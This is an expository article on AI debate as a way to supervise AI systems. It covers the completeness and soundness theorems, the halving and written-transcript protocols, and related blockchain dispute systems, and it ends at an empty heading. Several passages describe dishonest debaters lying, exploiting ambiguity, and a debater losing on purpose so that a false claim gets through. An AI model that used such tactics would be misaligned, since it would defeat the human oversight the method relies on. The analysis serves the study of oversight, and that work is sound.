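# Debate theorems in which the judge checks only one step

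## The debate game and what its theorems promise

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems that know more than their trainers. Researchers have since proved a series of theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, a debater who tells the truth can win even when the full argument is far too long for the judge to read.

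*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates its theorems with the example of legal drafting. Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to write contracts. To produce the training labels, someone has to judge whether each contract the model writes is good. The meaning of a contract depends on human judgement (in the worst case, a court's), and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a label is of little use unless it accounts for every passage. But checking every passage means paying an expert to read the whole document for a single label. The paper aims at a procedure in which a rater reads only a few sentences, the same number whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand, and the label is still correct.

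### The game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Most of the later theorems use a version in which Alice gives an answer and defends it while Bob disputes it. A fixed procedure called the verifier applies the rules and declares the winner. The verifier queries the judge on points that no rule can settle, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. In the 2018 game, the human acts as both verifier and judge.

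*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a dispute narrows. Alice has written a large software change. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice defends it by tracing the function on that input, step by step. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as Alice says. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can quickly check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

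The version number is evidence that the software works only if Bob attacked the weakest point he could find, because then Alice's surviving his attack means there was nothing worse to attack. Irving and colleagues hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. The theorems make this hope provable by replacing the people and the language models with mathematical stand-ins.

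### Oracles, transcripts and classes of problems

A machine *M* takes an input *x*, a string of *n* bits, and works on it for *T* steps. In practice *M* is a set of written instructions, for example to go through a contract clause by clause and compare each clause with what the client asked for. Many of the steps are mechanical. Others need judgement, and for these *M* consults an oracle, which answers yes or no to any question in a single step. The oracle is a black box, meaning that everyone may ask it questions but nobody may inspect how it arrives at the answers. Formally, an oracle is a function *O* from strings of *l* bits to {0, 1}, where *l* is the length of a question, and *M*ᴼ denotes *M* with access to *O*. In the 2023 paper the oracle stands for human judgement together with other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings, though a real judge may not resemble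 such a box.

The transcript is the record of the machine's run, a string *y* of *T* bits. The bit *y*ₜ is the one that *M* writes at step *t*, and the last bit, *y*_T, is the answer. To compute *y*ₜ, the machine reads only certain earlier bits of the transcript. An ordinary step reads a constant number of them, and a step that consults the oracle may read as many as *l*, the length of the question. Checking step *t* therefore requires only *y*ₜ, the bits it depends on, and at most one answer from the oracle, which makes spot checks possible. For the contract task, the transcript would be the complete written reasoning for why each passage is sound, and it would be much longer than the contract.

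Complexity theorists measure effort by how fast it grows with the length of the input, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and this is the usual dividing line between feasible and infeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives two examples. Euclid's algorithm, which determines whether two numbers share a factor, needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit of the smaller number. Factoring a single number by trial division takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with its number of digits. People can easily write down 400-digit numbers that are unlikely to be factored with any available computers and methods.

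Four classes of yes-or-no questions come up again and again in the debate theorems.

| Class | What puts a question in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers it in polynomial time | Do these two numbers share a factor? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Is there a way to assign true and false to the variables that makes this formula true? |
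| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in Go, with a limit on turns? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly of exponential length, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Does an exponentially large network, described by a small circuit, have a route through every node exactly once? |

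Each class contains the ones above it. Most complexity theorists believe that P is smaller than NP, though nobody has proved it. In debate, the classes describe which questions a supervisor with limited computing power can settle. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle the questions in P. If a single AI system supplies proofs for the judge to check, the judge can settle those in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that two debaters with unlimited computing power extend this to PSPACE. If the debaters have to answer questions in separate copies that cannot confer, the judge can settle the questions in NEXP.

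The contract example belongs to NP with an oracle, written NPᴼ. A problem is in this class if there is a polynomial-time machine *M* such that the answer for an input *x* is yes exactly when some string *w* of polynomial length, called the witness, makes *M*ᴼ(*x*, *w*) = 1. Here the witness is the contract plus its full justification, and a sufficiently patient expert could check all of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras regard such problems as arguably the most important for safety, since they include every case in which an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that the plan will work.

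### What it means for honesty to win

Let *L* be the set of inputs for which the right answer is yes, and suppose Alice claims that *x* is in *L*. A debate protocol consists of an honest strategy *A* for Alice, an honest strategy *B* for Bob, and a verifier *V* that outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. The protocol decides *L* with completeness *c* and soundness *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* below it, if two conditions hold:

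- Completeness: if *x* is in *L*, then for every strategy *B*′ that Bob might use against *A*, the probability that *V* outputs 1 is at least *c*.
- Soundness: if *x* is not in *L*, then for every strategy *A*′ that Alice might use against *B*, the probability that *V* outputs 1 is at most *s*.

Completeness protects an honest Alice whose answer is right, and soundness protects an honest Bob when her answer is wrong. If nothing in the debate is random, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, and the honest side always wins. If there is randomness, a constant gap between *c* and *s* is enough, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority result. The definition puts the honest side at a disadvantage by limiting the running time of the honest strategies *A* and *B* but not that of the opposing strategies *A*′ and *B*′.

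These conditions require a single honest strategy that succeeds against every opponent, which is much stronger than requiring that for every opponent there is some strategy that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has a reply that beats it, but no move beats all the others. A strategy here is a rule for replying, so an honest debater may still adapt to what the opponent says. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write the condition out turn by turn: for every first move by the liar there is an honest reply such that for every second move there is again an honest reply, and so on until the verifier rules for the honest side.

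Irving and colleagues give an example with two moves. Alice names a holiday destination, Bob names another, and a judge who can rank any two destinations picks the better one. Alice is sure to win only if she names a place that Bob can't beat. In symbols, she needs ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *q* is the question, *x* her answer, *y* his reply and *H* the judge.

The guarantee needs to cover every opponent because "the truth usually wins" describes only an average over some collection of opponents. Suppose an honest debater beats 95 per cent of the opponents in a test. Training rewards a debater for winning, so in effect it searches for strategies like those of the other 5 per cent, and once it finds one, that strategy stops being rare. If the guarantee covers every opponent, there is no such strategy to find. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, so there is no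 small set of contracts on which lying wins.

The soundness guarantee in prover-estimator debate has the weaker order of quantifiers. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that does well against it, but his strategy may depend on hers, and it does well only on average over the questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee with the strong order that holds on each question, for the same class of problems. They argue that this helps in practice because training is more stable when one strategy is best against every opponent.

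Even the strong form is a statement about which strategies exist. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras restate it in terms of payoffs, where the debater on the true side can secure an expected payoff above one half whatever the other does. This is a good reason to train debaters by having them play each other, but it doesn't prove that the training will find the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues list that as a further hope and describe how it might fail. Agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then start losing to liars.

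### Three costs

The definition in the 2023 paper assigns three numbers to a protocol: the time the honest debaters need, the time the verifier needs, and the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle. It is easy to make any one of these small by letting another grow.

The 2018 theorem assumes a polynomial-time judge and puts no limit on the debaters' computation, so an honest debater may have to simulate a computation of exponential length, which no real system could do. If the judge instead checks every step of the transcript, the debaters avoid most of the work, but the checking uses the human time that debate is meant to save. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a protocol doubly efficient when the honest debaters run in polynomial time, the verifier's time grows at most linearly with the input and with the length of a question, and the number of questions grows more slowly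 than the input and is ideally constant.

Li and colleagues illustrate how debate shifts work from the judge to the debaters. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on ten supporting claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million small claims at the bottom. A judge who checks them all answers a million questions. Doubly-efficient debate reduces this to one question, but the debaters still have to work through roughly the whole million, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

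Counting questions to the oracle leaves out how much the verifier has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, therefore counts the bits of the input and of the debaters' messages that the verifier has to inspect. It shows that a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem that polynomial-length debates can decide with a polynomial-time verifier, so doubling the input length *n* adds only a constant number of bits. However, the paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and its measure doesn't include their work or the length of the debate.

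### Who asks the judge, and when

In the theorems, Alice, Bob and the verifier all consult the same oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that in practice the debaters and the verifier would do this very differently. During training, a debater "consults the oracle" by predicting what a human rater would say, using what it learned in pretraining or in earlier debates, which takes no human time. When the verifier consults the oracle, a real person answers. The human labour in one training debate therefore depends only on how many questions the verifier asks. In the contract case, Alice and Bob might between them predict a rater's opinion of thousands of passages, and the rater would then look only at the one they ended up disputing.

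Irving and colleagues suggest saving still more human time by training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people would decide only some of the debates.

After training, when a user wants a contract, Alice and Bob still debate, but without consulting a person. The user accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. The 2018 proposal doesn't require a debate at this stage. The system can simply give its answer because debate has already served its purpose in training, although agents may simulate debates to strengthen their answers.

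The difference affects what we have to trust. Completeness and soundness apply to debates in which the verifier can get its question answered, which it can't do when the system is in use. If Alice answers without a debate, we can trust her answer only if training has made her honest. If Bob keeps monitoring her answers, a bad contract is accepted only when Alice makes a mistake and Bob doesn't report it. That is safer, though perhaps by less than it seems, because both predict the judge using what may be much the same pretraining and could easily be wrong about the same clause.

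## Halving a dispute until one step is left

If the verifier can check only one step of a long computation, the debaters have to lead it to a step worth checking. The simplest way is to halve the dispute repeatedly. Irving and colleagues use this method to explain why a long chain of reasoning doesn't need a long debate. Alice states the result of the first half of the chain, and the debaters then argue about only one of the two halves.

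### A dispute over a million steps

The protocol works with configurations. A configuration is everything needed to continue the machine *M*'s computation from a given moment: the contents of its memory, the position it is reading, and its place in its instructions.

Suppose *M* adds up 1,048,576 invoices, one per step. Everyone can look at the invoices, so *M* only has to store its position in the list and the running total. The true total is £52,000,000, but Alice claims it is £52,000,100. Bob disputes this, and the debate goes as follows.

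1. Alice states the configuration that *M* supposedly reaches halfway through, which here means the running total after 524,288 invoices.
2. Bob says which half is wrong, the steps before this midpoint or the steps after it.
3. The half that Bob names becomes the whole dispute, and the debaters return to the first instruction.
4. When only one step is left, the verifier carries it out. If the result matches Alice's claim, she wins, and otherwise Bob does.

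Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, this takes 20 rounds. 524,288 steps remain in dispute after one round, 1,024 after ten, and one after twenty. The verifier then looks up one invoice and does one addition. Doubling the number of invoices would add only one round.

Whatever midpoint Alice chooses, a false claim has at least one false half. *M* is deterministic, meaning that each configuration has only one possible successor, so if both halves were true, the whole claim would be true. Suppose the true total after 524,288 invoices is £25,000,000. If Alice states this figure, she must claim that the remaining invoices add up to £27,000,100, which is £100 too much. If she states £25,000,100, the first half is false. If she splits the error by stating £25,000,060, both halves are false and Bob can attack either. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the last remaining step is also false, and the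 verifier sees that the addition is wrong.

Bob can run *M* himself and compare Alice's midpoint with his own. If the two differ, he points to the first half, and if they agree, he points to the second. The disputed stretch then always starts from a configuration that both debaters accept and ends in one that they disagree about.

When Alice's answer is right, she runs *M* once and reports the configurations it passes through. Both halves are then true in every round, so it doesn't matter which one Bob picks.

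The halving procedure depends on *M* being deterministic, as Irving and colleagues point out. If a step involved chance, two honest runs could reach different configurations at the midpoint, so a difference between Alice's configuration and Bob's would not prove that either had lied.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

Irving and colleagues apply the method to a much larger problem, counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. Bob says which half she got wrong, and she splits that half in the same way, until a single number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test that last number for primality.

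The general theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For each such problem, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer after a debate of polynomially many statements, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally.

The idea of the proof is to write the halving game as a logical formula. Let *R*(*z*, *z*′, *t*) stand for the claim that *M* gets from configuration *z* to configuration *z*′ in *t* steps. This claim is true exactly when there is some middle configuration *m* for which both halves hold:

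*R*(*z*, *z*′, *t*) ⇔ ∃*m* [ *R*(*z*, *m*, *t*/2) and *R*(*m*, *z*′, *t*/2) ]

The "and" means "for every half Bob might choose", so Alice's move corresponds to ∃ and Bob's to ∀. Expanding each *R* in the same way gives a formula ∃*m*₁ ∀*b*₁ ∃*m*₂ ∀*b*₂ …, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are Bob's choices of half. The quantifiers follow the order of play, and the formula ends in a claim about one step, which the judge can check.

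The formula is short enough because limited memory also limits how long *M* can run. A machine with *S* bits of memory has roughly 2^*S* possible configurations. If it repeated one, it would loop forever, so a machine that halts can't take more steps than it has configurations. Halving 2^*S* steps down to one takes *S* rounds. With 1,000 bits of memory, *M* might run for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but little more than 1,000 rounds of debate would settle a dispute about the run.

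Debate can't go beyond PSPACE either. A machine can work out who wins a debate of polynomial length by trying the possible exchanges one after another, reusing the same memory. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

Irving and colleagues show that each additional turn lets the judge decide problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. To cover all of PSPACE, they let the number of turns grow with the length of the question.

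The mathematics is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines that switch between two kinds of choice. At some points the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at others only if all continuations do. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. In a debate, each of the two players makes one kind of choice. The 2018 proof takes only a few lines because it relies on a textbook theorem about alternating formulas. That paper adds the proposal to train AI systems as the players, with a human as the judge.

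### What halving costs

The PSPACE theorem says nothing about how hard the debaters have to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues supply this in Theorem 5.1 of their 2023 paper. Suppose a machine *M* with access to an oracle decides a problem in *T* steps, using *S* bits of memory. Then there is a debate protocol in which

- the honest debaters do O(*T* log *T*) work,
- the verifier does O(*S* log *T*) work, and
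- the verifier puts O(1) questions to the oracle.

The notation O(…) means "at most some constant multiple of", so O(1) is a number that doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The protocol is deterministic, so the honest side wins every time.

The debaters' running time is close to that of *M*. Alice runs *M* once. In the proof, Bob checks both halves in each round, which takes *T* steps in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on, for a total of less than 2*T*. In a dispute over 1,048,576 steps, he simulates 2,097,150 steps. The extra factor of log *T* arises because the debaters may have to handle *M*'s reading position at every step, and writing down that position can take about log *T* bits.

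The verifier reads one *S*-bit configuration in each of log *T* rounds, for a total of *S* log *T* bits. With 10,000 bits of memory and 20 rounds, that is about 200,000 bits. The verifier then carries out one step of *M*. A step can query the oracle at most once, so the verifier needs at most one query, however many *M* would make in a full run.

In the protocol as the paper specifies it, Bob's signal that he disputes the first half sends the debate into the second half, and vice versa. This is evidently a mistake, since the proof requires the debate to continue in the half he disputes.

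For comparison, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the best result they know of for a verifier with a single untrusted prover. The verifier's work there grows with *S*² instead of *S*, and the protocol is much more complicated.

How good O(*S* log *T*) is depends on how much *M* has to remember. The invoice machine needs only a counter and a total. A machine that checks a contract may need to look back at any earlier passage and at the reasons given for it, so its memory could be nearly as long as its whole run. If *S* is close to *T*, the verifier has to read more than *T* bits. The judge still answers only one question, but the verifier's own work is no longer small compared with running *M*. (A protocol in which Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one error avoids this cost.)

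### When the last step is a machine instruction

Cryptographers use halving to settle disputes between computers. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client with a weak computer who pays several powerful servers to run the same program. If the servers return different results, the client referees a dispute between them. The client is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the computation. The paper also describes Quin, a prototype that handles ordinary Windows programs and was tested on live cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), refereed delegation protocols are simpler and considerably more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover.

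A configuration of a real computer includes its whole memory, which is too much to send to the referee in every round, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the method. Each party hashes every word of its machine's memory, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the entire memory. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a particular word is in the memory, a party supplies the word and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, and the referee recomputes the path. For a memory of a million words, the path has about 20 hashes.

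The referee uses these fingerprints to find a step where the two parties' hashes agree beforehand and differ afterward. It then asks one party for a list of everything the machine read and wrote during that step, with the hashes that connect each value to the agreed memory. The referee carries out the instruction itself, updates the hash, and compares the result with the hash that party claimed.

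In Nehab and Teixeira's analysis, the referee's work grows as *k* log *t* + *k* log *s*, where *k* is the size of a hash, *t* the number of steps and *s* the size of the memory. For about a million steps and about a million words of memory, this is about 40 hashes, up to a constant factor. If the referee read 20 complete configurations instead, it would have to read about 21 million words.

This saving comes with a weaker guarantee than Theorem 5.1. The debate theorems allow the dishonest side unlimited computing power, which would let it find two different memories with the same hash. Hashing protects the referee only against a dishonest side that can't find such a pair, but that is good enough for renting servers.

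Blockchains made the method commercially useful. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program whose results the ledger enforces. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) explain in *Arbitrum* that on Ethereum every one of these computers has to repeat every step of every contract, which is slow and expensive. In their system, a few designated managers run the program elsewhere. One manager puts down a deposit and announces the new state. If nobody objects within a set time, the blockchain accepts it. If another manager objects, that manager also puts down a deposit. The first manager then splits the disputed claim into two claims of equal length, and the challenger picks one to contest. They repeat this until a single instruction remains, and the first manager has to prove that it was carried out correctly. The loser forfeits the deposit,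 half to the winner and half to the computers that ran the check.

Arbitrum's developers designed its machine to keep this last proof small. In a forum post, *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, they say it is always under 500 bytes and usually around 200.

In Arbitrum, if a manager announces a state, gets challenged and wins, the blockchain still doesn't accept the state, and the manager has to announce it again. Kalodner and colleagues considered accepting it but decided against this, because a dishonest challenger could lose on purpose to get a false state through. A state therefore counts as correct only if every manager has had the chance to object and none has. AI debate has no such rule. Training rewards Alice for a win even if Bob lost on purpose. Soundness concerns debates in which Bob plays his honest strategy, so it doesn't protect against this.

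The final check causes no difficulty in these systems. The designers have specified completely what each instruction does to the machine's memory, so anyone who carries out the instruction correctly gets the same result. The Merkle tree ensures that the referee applies the instruction to the memory both parties agreed on, and the check takes very little time. In *Dave* (2024), a later protocol for blockchain disputes, an honest party can never lose at this stage, so it would be safe to permanently discard any claim that fails the check. But if the last step is to decide whether a clause is ambiguous, two careful people may disagree, and no specification settles which of them is right.

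Even on a blockchain, the check establishes only that the machine followed its program, not that the program is fair. Kalodner and colleagues leave users to judge fairness, since they can ignore any program whose code they dislike. In AI debate, the program is a set of written instructions for judging an answer, and even a perfectly refereed debate will enforce bad instructions.

### Finding the false half

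Servers and managers can tell which half of a dispute is false because they have run the program. The PSPACE theorem also covers programs that would take too long for anyone to run. If a machine uses polynomial memory but takes exponentially many steps, the verifier's *S* log *T* in Theorem 5.1 is still polynomial, while the debaters' *T* log *T* is exponential.

Debaters can need far more computation than the judge. A debate about the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰ lasts 200 rounds, and the judge's part is easy. But when Alice states how many primes lie in the lower half, Bob has to know whether she is right. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second.

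If Bob can't do the count, he has to guess. Suppose Alice has arranged her lie so that only one half is false in each round. Bob then picks the false half with probability 1/2. In a dispute of 20 rounds, he reaches the false step with probability 1 in 1,048,576, which is no better than choosing a step at random at the start. One wrong guess moves the dispute to a stretch where Alice's claim is true. If she can compute the rest, she tells the truth from then on and Bob loses the debate.

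An honest Alice has the same problem. Suppose she has the correct total but can't count the primes in the lower half. If she gives too high a figure for the lower half, the figure this implies for the upper half is too low. Both figures are then wrong, and Bob may win even though her total was right.

Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and they describe the complexity classes as analogies. For questions that are too hard, they want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. They illustrate this with a game that may be too long to finish in a debate of 100 moves. Alice says 100 moves won't be enough, and she proves it by holding out for that long. The judge can see when the moves have run out. In the prime debate, 200 rounds are plenty, but the debaters lack computing time, and the judge has no comparable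 way to observe that.

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debaters never need to do exponential work, but the guarantee covers only computations they can carry out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether honest debaters could have an efficient strategy for any computation whose complete record is too long for a person to check even in principle.

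## Writing out every step and pointing to one error

Halving works badly when the machine uses a lot of memory, because the verifier reads a whole configuration in every round. Alice can avoid this by writing out the entire transcript at the start. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step.

In the million-invoice example, Alice writes down the running total after each of the 1,048,576 invoices, ending with £52,000,100, which is £100 too much. Bob adds up the invoices himself. His totals first differ from hers at invoice 700,001, so he sends the verifier that number, and the dispute takes one round instead of twenty. The verifier reads Alice's total before that invoice, the invoice itself and her total after it, and does one addition.

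Bob is safe if he points to the first step where Alice's transcript differs from his, because everything that step depends on is still right and only the step itself can be wrong. He could lose by pointing to a later step. After the first mistake all of Alice's totals are £100 too high, but she may have added every later invoice correctly. In that case, if Bob points to invoice 800,000, the verifier finds a correct addition and Alice wins.

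The advantage over halving is larger for a task like checking a contract. Suppose Alice concludes at step 90,000 that clause 212 is consistent with clause 3, relying on what she established about the two clauses at steps 1,500 and 70,000. The verifier reads only these three entries. With halving, every configuration would have to include all earlier findings Alice might still need.

### Questioning copies that can't confer

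In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a debate with cross-examination. Their definition lets the verifier look up chosen parts of the transcript without reading the rest, and it lets all parties question separate copies of either debater that can't communicate with each other. The protocol above uses only the selective reading, not the older idea of questioning copies.

The method of writing out every step and pointing to one error dates from 2020, when *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described debates between people that the team had run at OpenAI. They were looking for rules under which an honest expert reliably beats a dishonest one. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, and the team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often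 dodge questions. When the team made debaters narrow the dispute to a single claim, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity instead.

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice and air together, which doesn't change, or by the ice alone, which increases but doesn't make the water spill. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining the trick took more words than the judge had time to read.

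In cross-examination, the honest debater takes a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the claim and asks which meaning it intended. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose its answer to protect that step. If repeated copies give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false on that meaning. If they contradict one another, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes the judge's time only when someone quotes an answer.

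Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes, such as going back to an earlier round when a debater seems to have changed an answer to suit the situation. Copying a language model as it was in an earlier round is easy, because one can run it again without the later messages. The team thought cross-examination helped in practice, though this was an impression from debates they mostly ran among themselves.

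### From PSPACE to NEXP

Copies also let debate settle harder problems, at least in theory. In a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose configurations are too long for the judge to read, Alice can give only a vague description of the midpoint, which may fit a huge number of configurations. Some of these follow from the starting point and others lead to the claimed end. Even if no single configuration does both, Bob can't tell which half to attack.

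With cross-examination, Bob can ask a fresh copy of Alice, taken from before the debate began, for any single bit of any configuration. Suppose the copies give one of the two answers to each such question more than half the time. Their usual answers then determine a complete transcript of exponential length, although nobody has written it down. If Alice's claim is false, this transcript contains a false step, and Bob can steer the debate to it by repeatedly halving the stretch in dispute. The judge can read the few bits that the step involves. If Alice gives the same bits as her copies usually do, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks several fresh copies for that bit and shows the judge that she has contradicted herself.

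Barnes and colleagues therefore claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. One NEXP problem is to find a route that visits every node of an exponentially large network exactly once. Alice could never send the judge the whole route, but a copy of her can say which node comes at any given position, and that answer is short.

The claim requires debaters with unlimited computing power, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. Bob also has to know how copies of Alice would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, reasoning that the two debaters are copies of one model and so each knows everything the other knows. This is a strong assumption, since two copies of a model may spend their time working on different things.

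Another difficulty is that these results assume both sides play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a forum post that sorts methods of supervising AI by the problems they can settle, puts debate with cross-examination in a separate class, but notes that even ordinary debate reaches a smaller class without optimal play. Barnes and colleagues suspected that there may be no optimal play with cross-examination. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and nobody can communicate in secret. The opponents can use whatever a player uses to predict its teammate. Similarly, a debater under cross-examination has to agree with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy.

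These worries don't arise when Alice writes out the whole transcript. She has committed herself to every step, so Bob doesn't need to question copies of her. But the transcript has to be short enough for her to write.

### What the written transcript costs

Theorem 5.3 of the 2023 paper gives the costs. Suppose a machine *M* with access to an oracle decides a problem in *T* steps, and its questions to the oracle have length *l*. Then there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which

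- the honest debaters do O(*T* log *T*) work,
- the verifier does O(*l* log *T*) work, and
- the verifier puts O(1) questions to the oracle.

Nothing in the protocol is random, and the honest side always wins.

To prove this, first suppose the right answer is yes. Alice runs *M* and writes down the true transcript. Every step follows from the ones it depends on, so the check succeeds wherever Bob points. Now suppose the right answer is no. The true transcript ends in 0, but Alice needs one that ends in 1, so hers must differ from the true one somewhere. The first difference is a false step, which Bob finds by running *M*, and the verifier rules against Alice. Each honest debater runs *M* once, which takes *T* steps, with the same extra factor of log *T* as in halving. The verifier reads at most about *l* bits, each with an address of about log *T* bits, and then carries out one step of *M*,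 which may include one oracle query.

The paper's description of the protocol leaves two details open. The verifier has to check that Alice's transcript ends in 1, since otherwise she could win by writing out a correct computation of the answer "no". Bob also supplies the list of earlier bits that his chosen step uses, and the proof doesn't cover the case where he lists the wrong bits to make a correct step look false. Both are easy to fix if the instructions set in advance which earlier bits each step uses. The verifier can then work out the list itself and read one extra bit at the end.

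| | Halving | Written transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debaters' work | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Verifier's work | O(*S* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) |
| Questions to the oracle | O(1) | O(1) |
| Rounds | about log *T* | 1 |
| Bits Alice writes | about *S* log *T* | *T* |

The verifier's work no longer depends on the memory *S*. For a run of about a million steps with questions of 1,000 bits, the verifier handles around 20,000 bits, up to a constant factor. If the machine's memory were nearly as long as its run, halving would require the verifier to handle around 20 million bits.

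If Alice writes that a rater would find clause 41 clear and Bob disputes it, the verifier asks a rater, so the proof doesn't rely on either debater to report the rater's judgment honestly. The theorem assumes that the rater's answer is always the same and always right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this check to process-based feedback, in which people supervise how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

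### When Alice proposes the plan

Theorem 5.3 takes the instructions *M* as given. Theorem 7.1 covers the problems in NPᴼ, where Alice must also propose a solution and argue for it. She first states a witness *w*, which might be a plan and its justification. The debaters then run the same protocol on a machine *M* that checks the witness, given the question *x* and *w*.

In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and wants a plan for answering the question, a justification of each step, and the result of carrying out the plan. The plan might be to collect all the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. The machine *M* checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then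 carries out the plan. This may take hundreds of human judgements, because someone has to decide for each study whether it has a clear flaw. In the debate, Alice writes down all these decisions. If Bob thinks she was wrong to discard a study, only that study goes to a rater.

The proof adds little to the previous one. If a good plan exists, Alice states it and every check succeeds. If none exists, *M* rejects any plan she proposes, so her transcript of *M* accepting it must contain a false step. To find it, Bob only has to run *M* on her plan, and he doesn't have to search for a better one. The same applies when a good plan exists but Alice proposes a bad one. In that case, Bob's win shows that her plan fails, not that the problem has no solution.

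The bounds are the same as in Theorem 5.3. (Theorem 7.1 gives the debaters' work as O(*T*), but its proof refers to Theorem 5.3, which gives O(*T* log *T*).) These bounds exclude the work of finding the witness. Theorem 7.1 assumes that Alice already has a good plan if one exists, and finding it may be by far the hardest part.

### An argument that a person could have checked

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key requirement and limitation of these results is that the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument in natural language, all of which a sufficiently careful person could check. Although the judge in a debate checks only one step, every step has to be checkable.

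The argument can be very long. If it had a million steps of 30 words each, reading it at 250 words a minute would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The theorem covers this case, and the rater reads only one step.

This method doesn't cover an answer that the system can't break into steps. For example, a model may have learned from a vast number of old contracts that a certain phrase tends to lead to lawsuits, without being able to say why. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a toy made from a loose spring. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The team avoided such questions and said they didn't expect debate to work when a debater has only empirical evidence and no explanation.

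Each step also has to make sense on its own. This was hard in the physics debates, because a small piece of an argument tends to become ambiguous without the surrounding text. In the theorem, the question put to the oracle has to include everything the rater needs, and *l* is the length of that question. If a clause is clear only in light of the whole contract, the question has to include the whole contract. The rater still answers only one question, but has to read the entire document to give that one label.

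Alice could shorten the transcript by stating larger claims and omitting the steps that support them, but then Bob may know that one of the claims is false without being able to find out which.

### How many bits the verifier has to read

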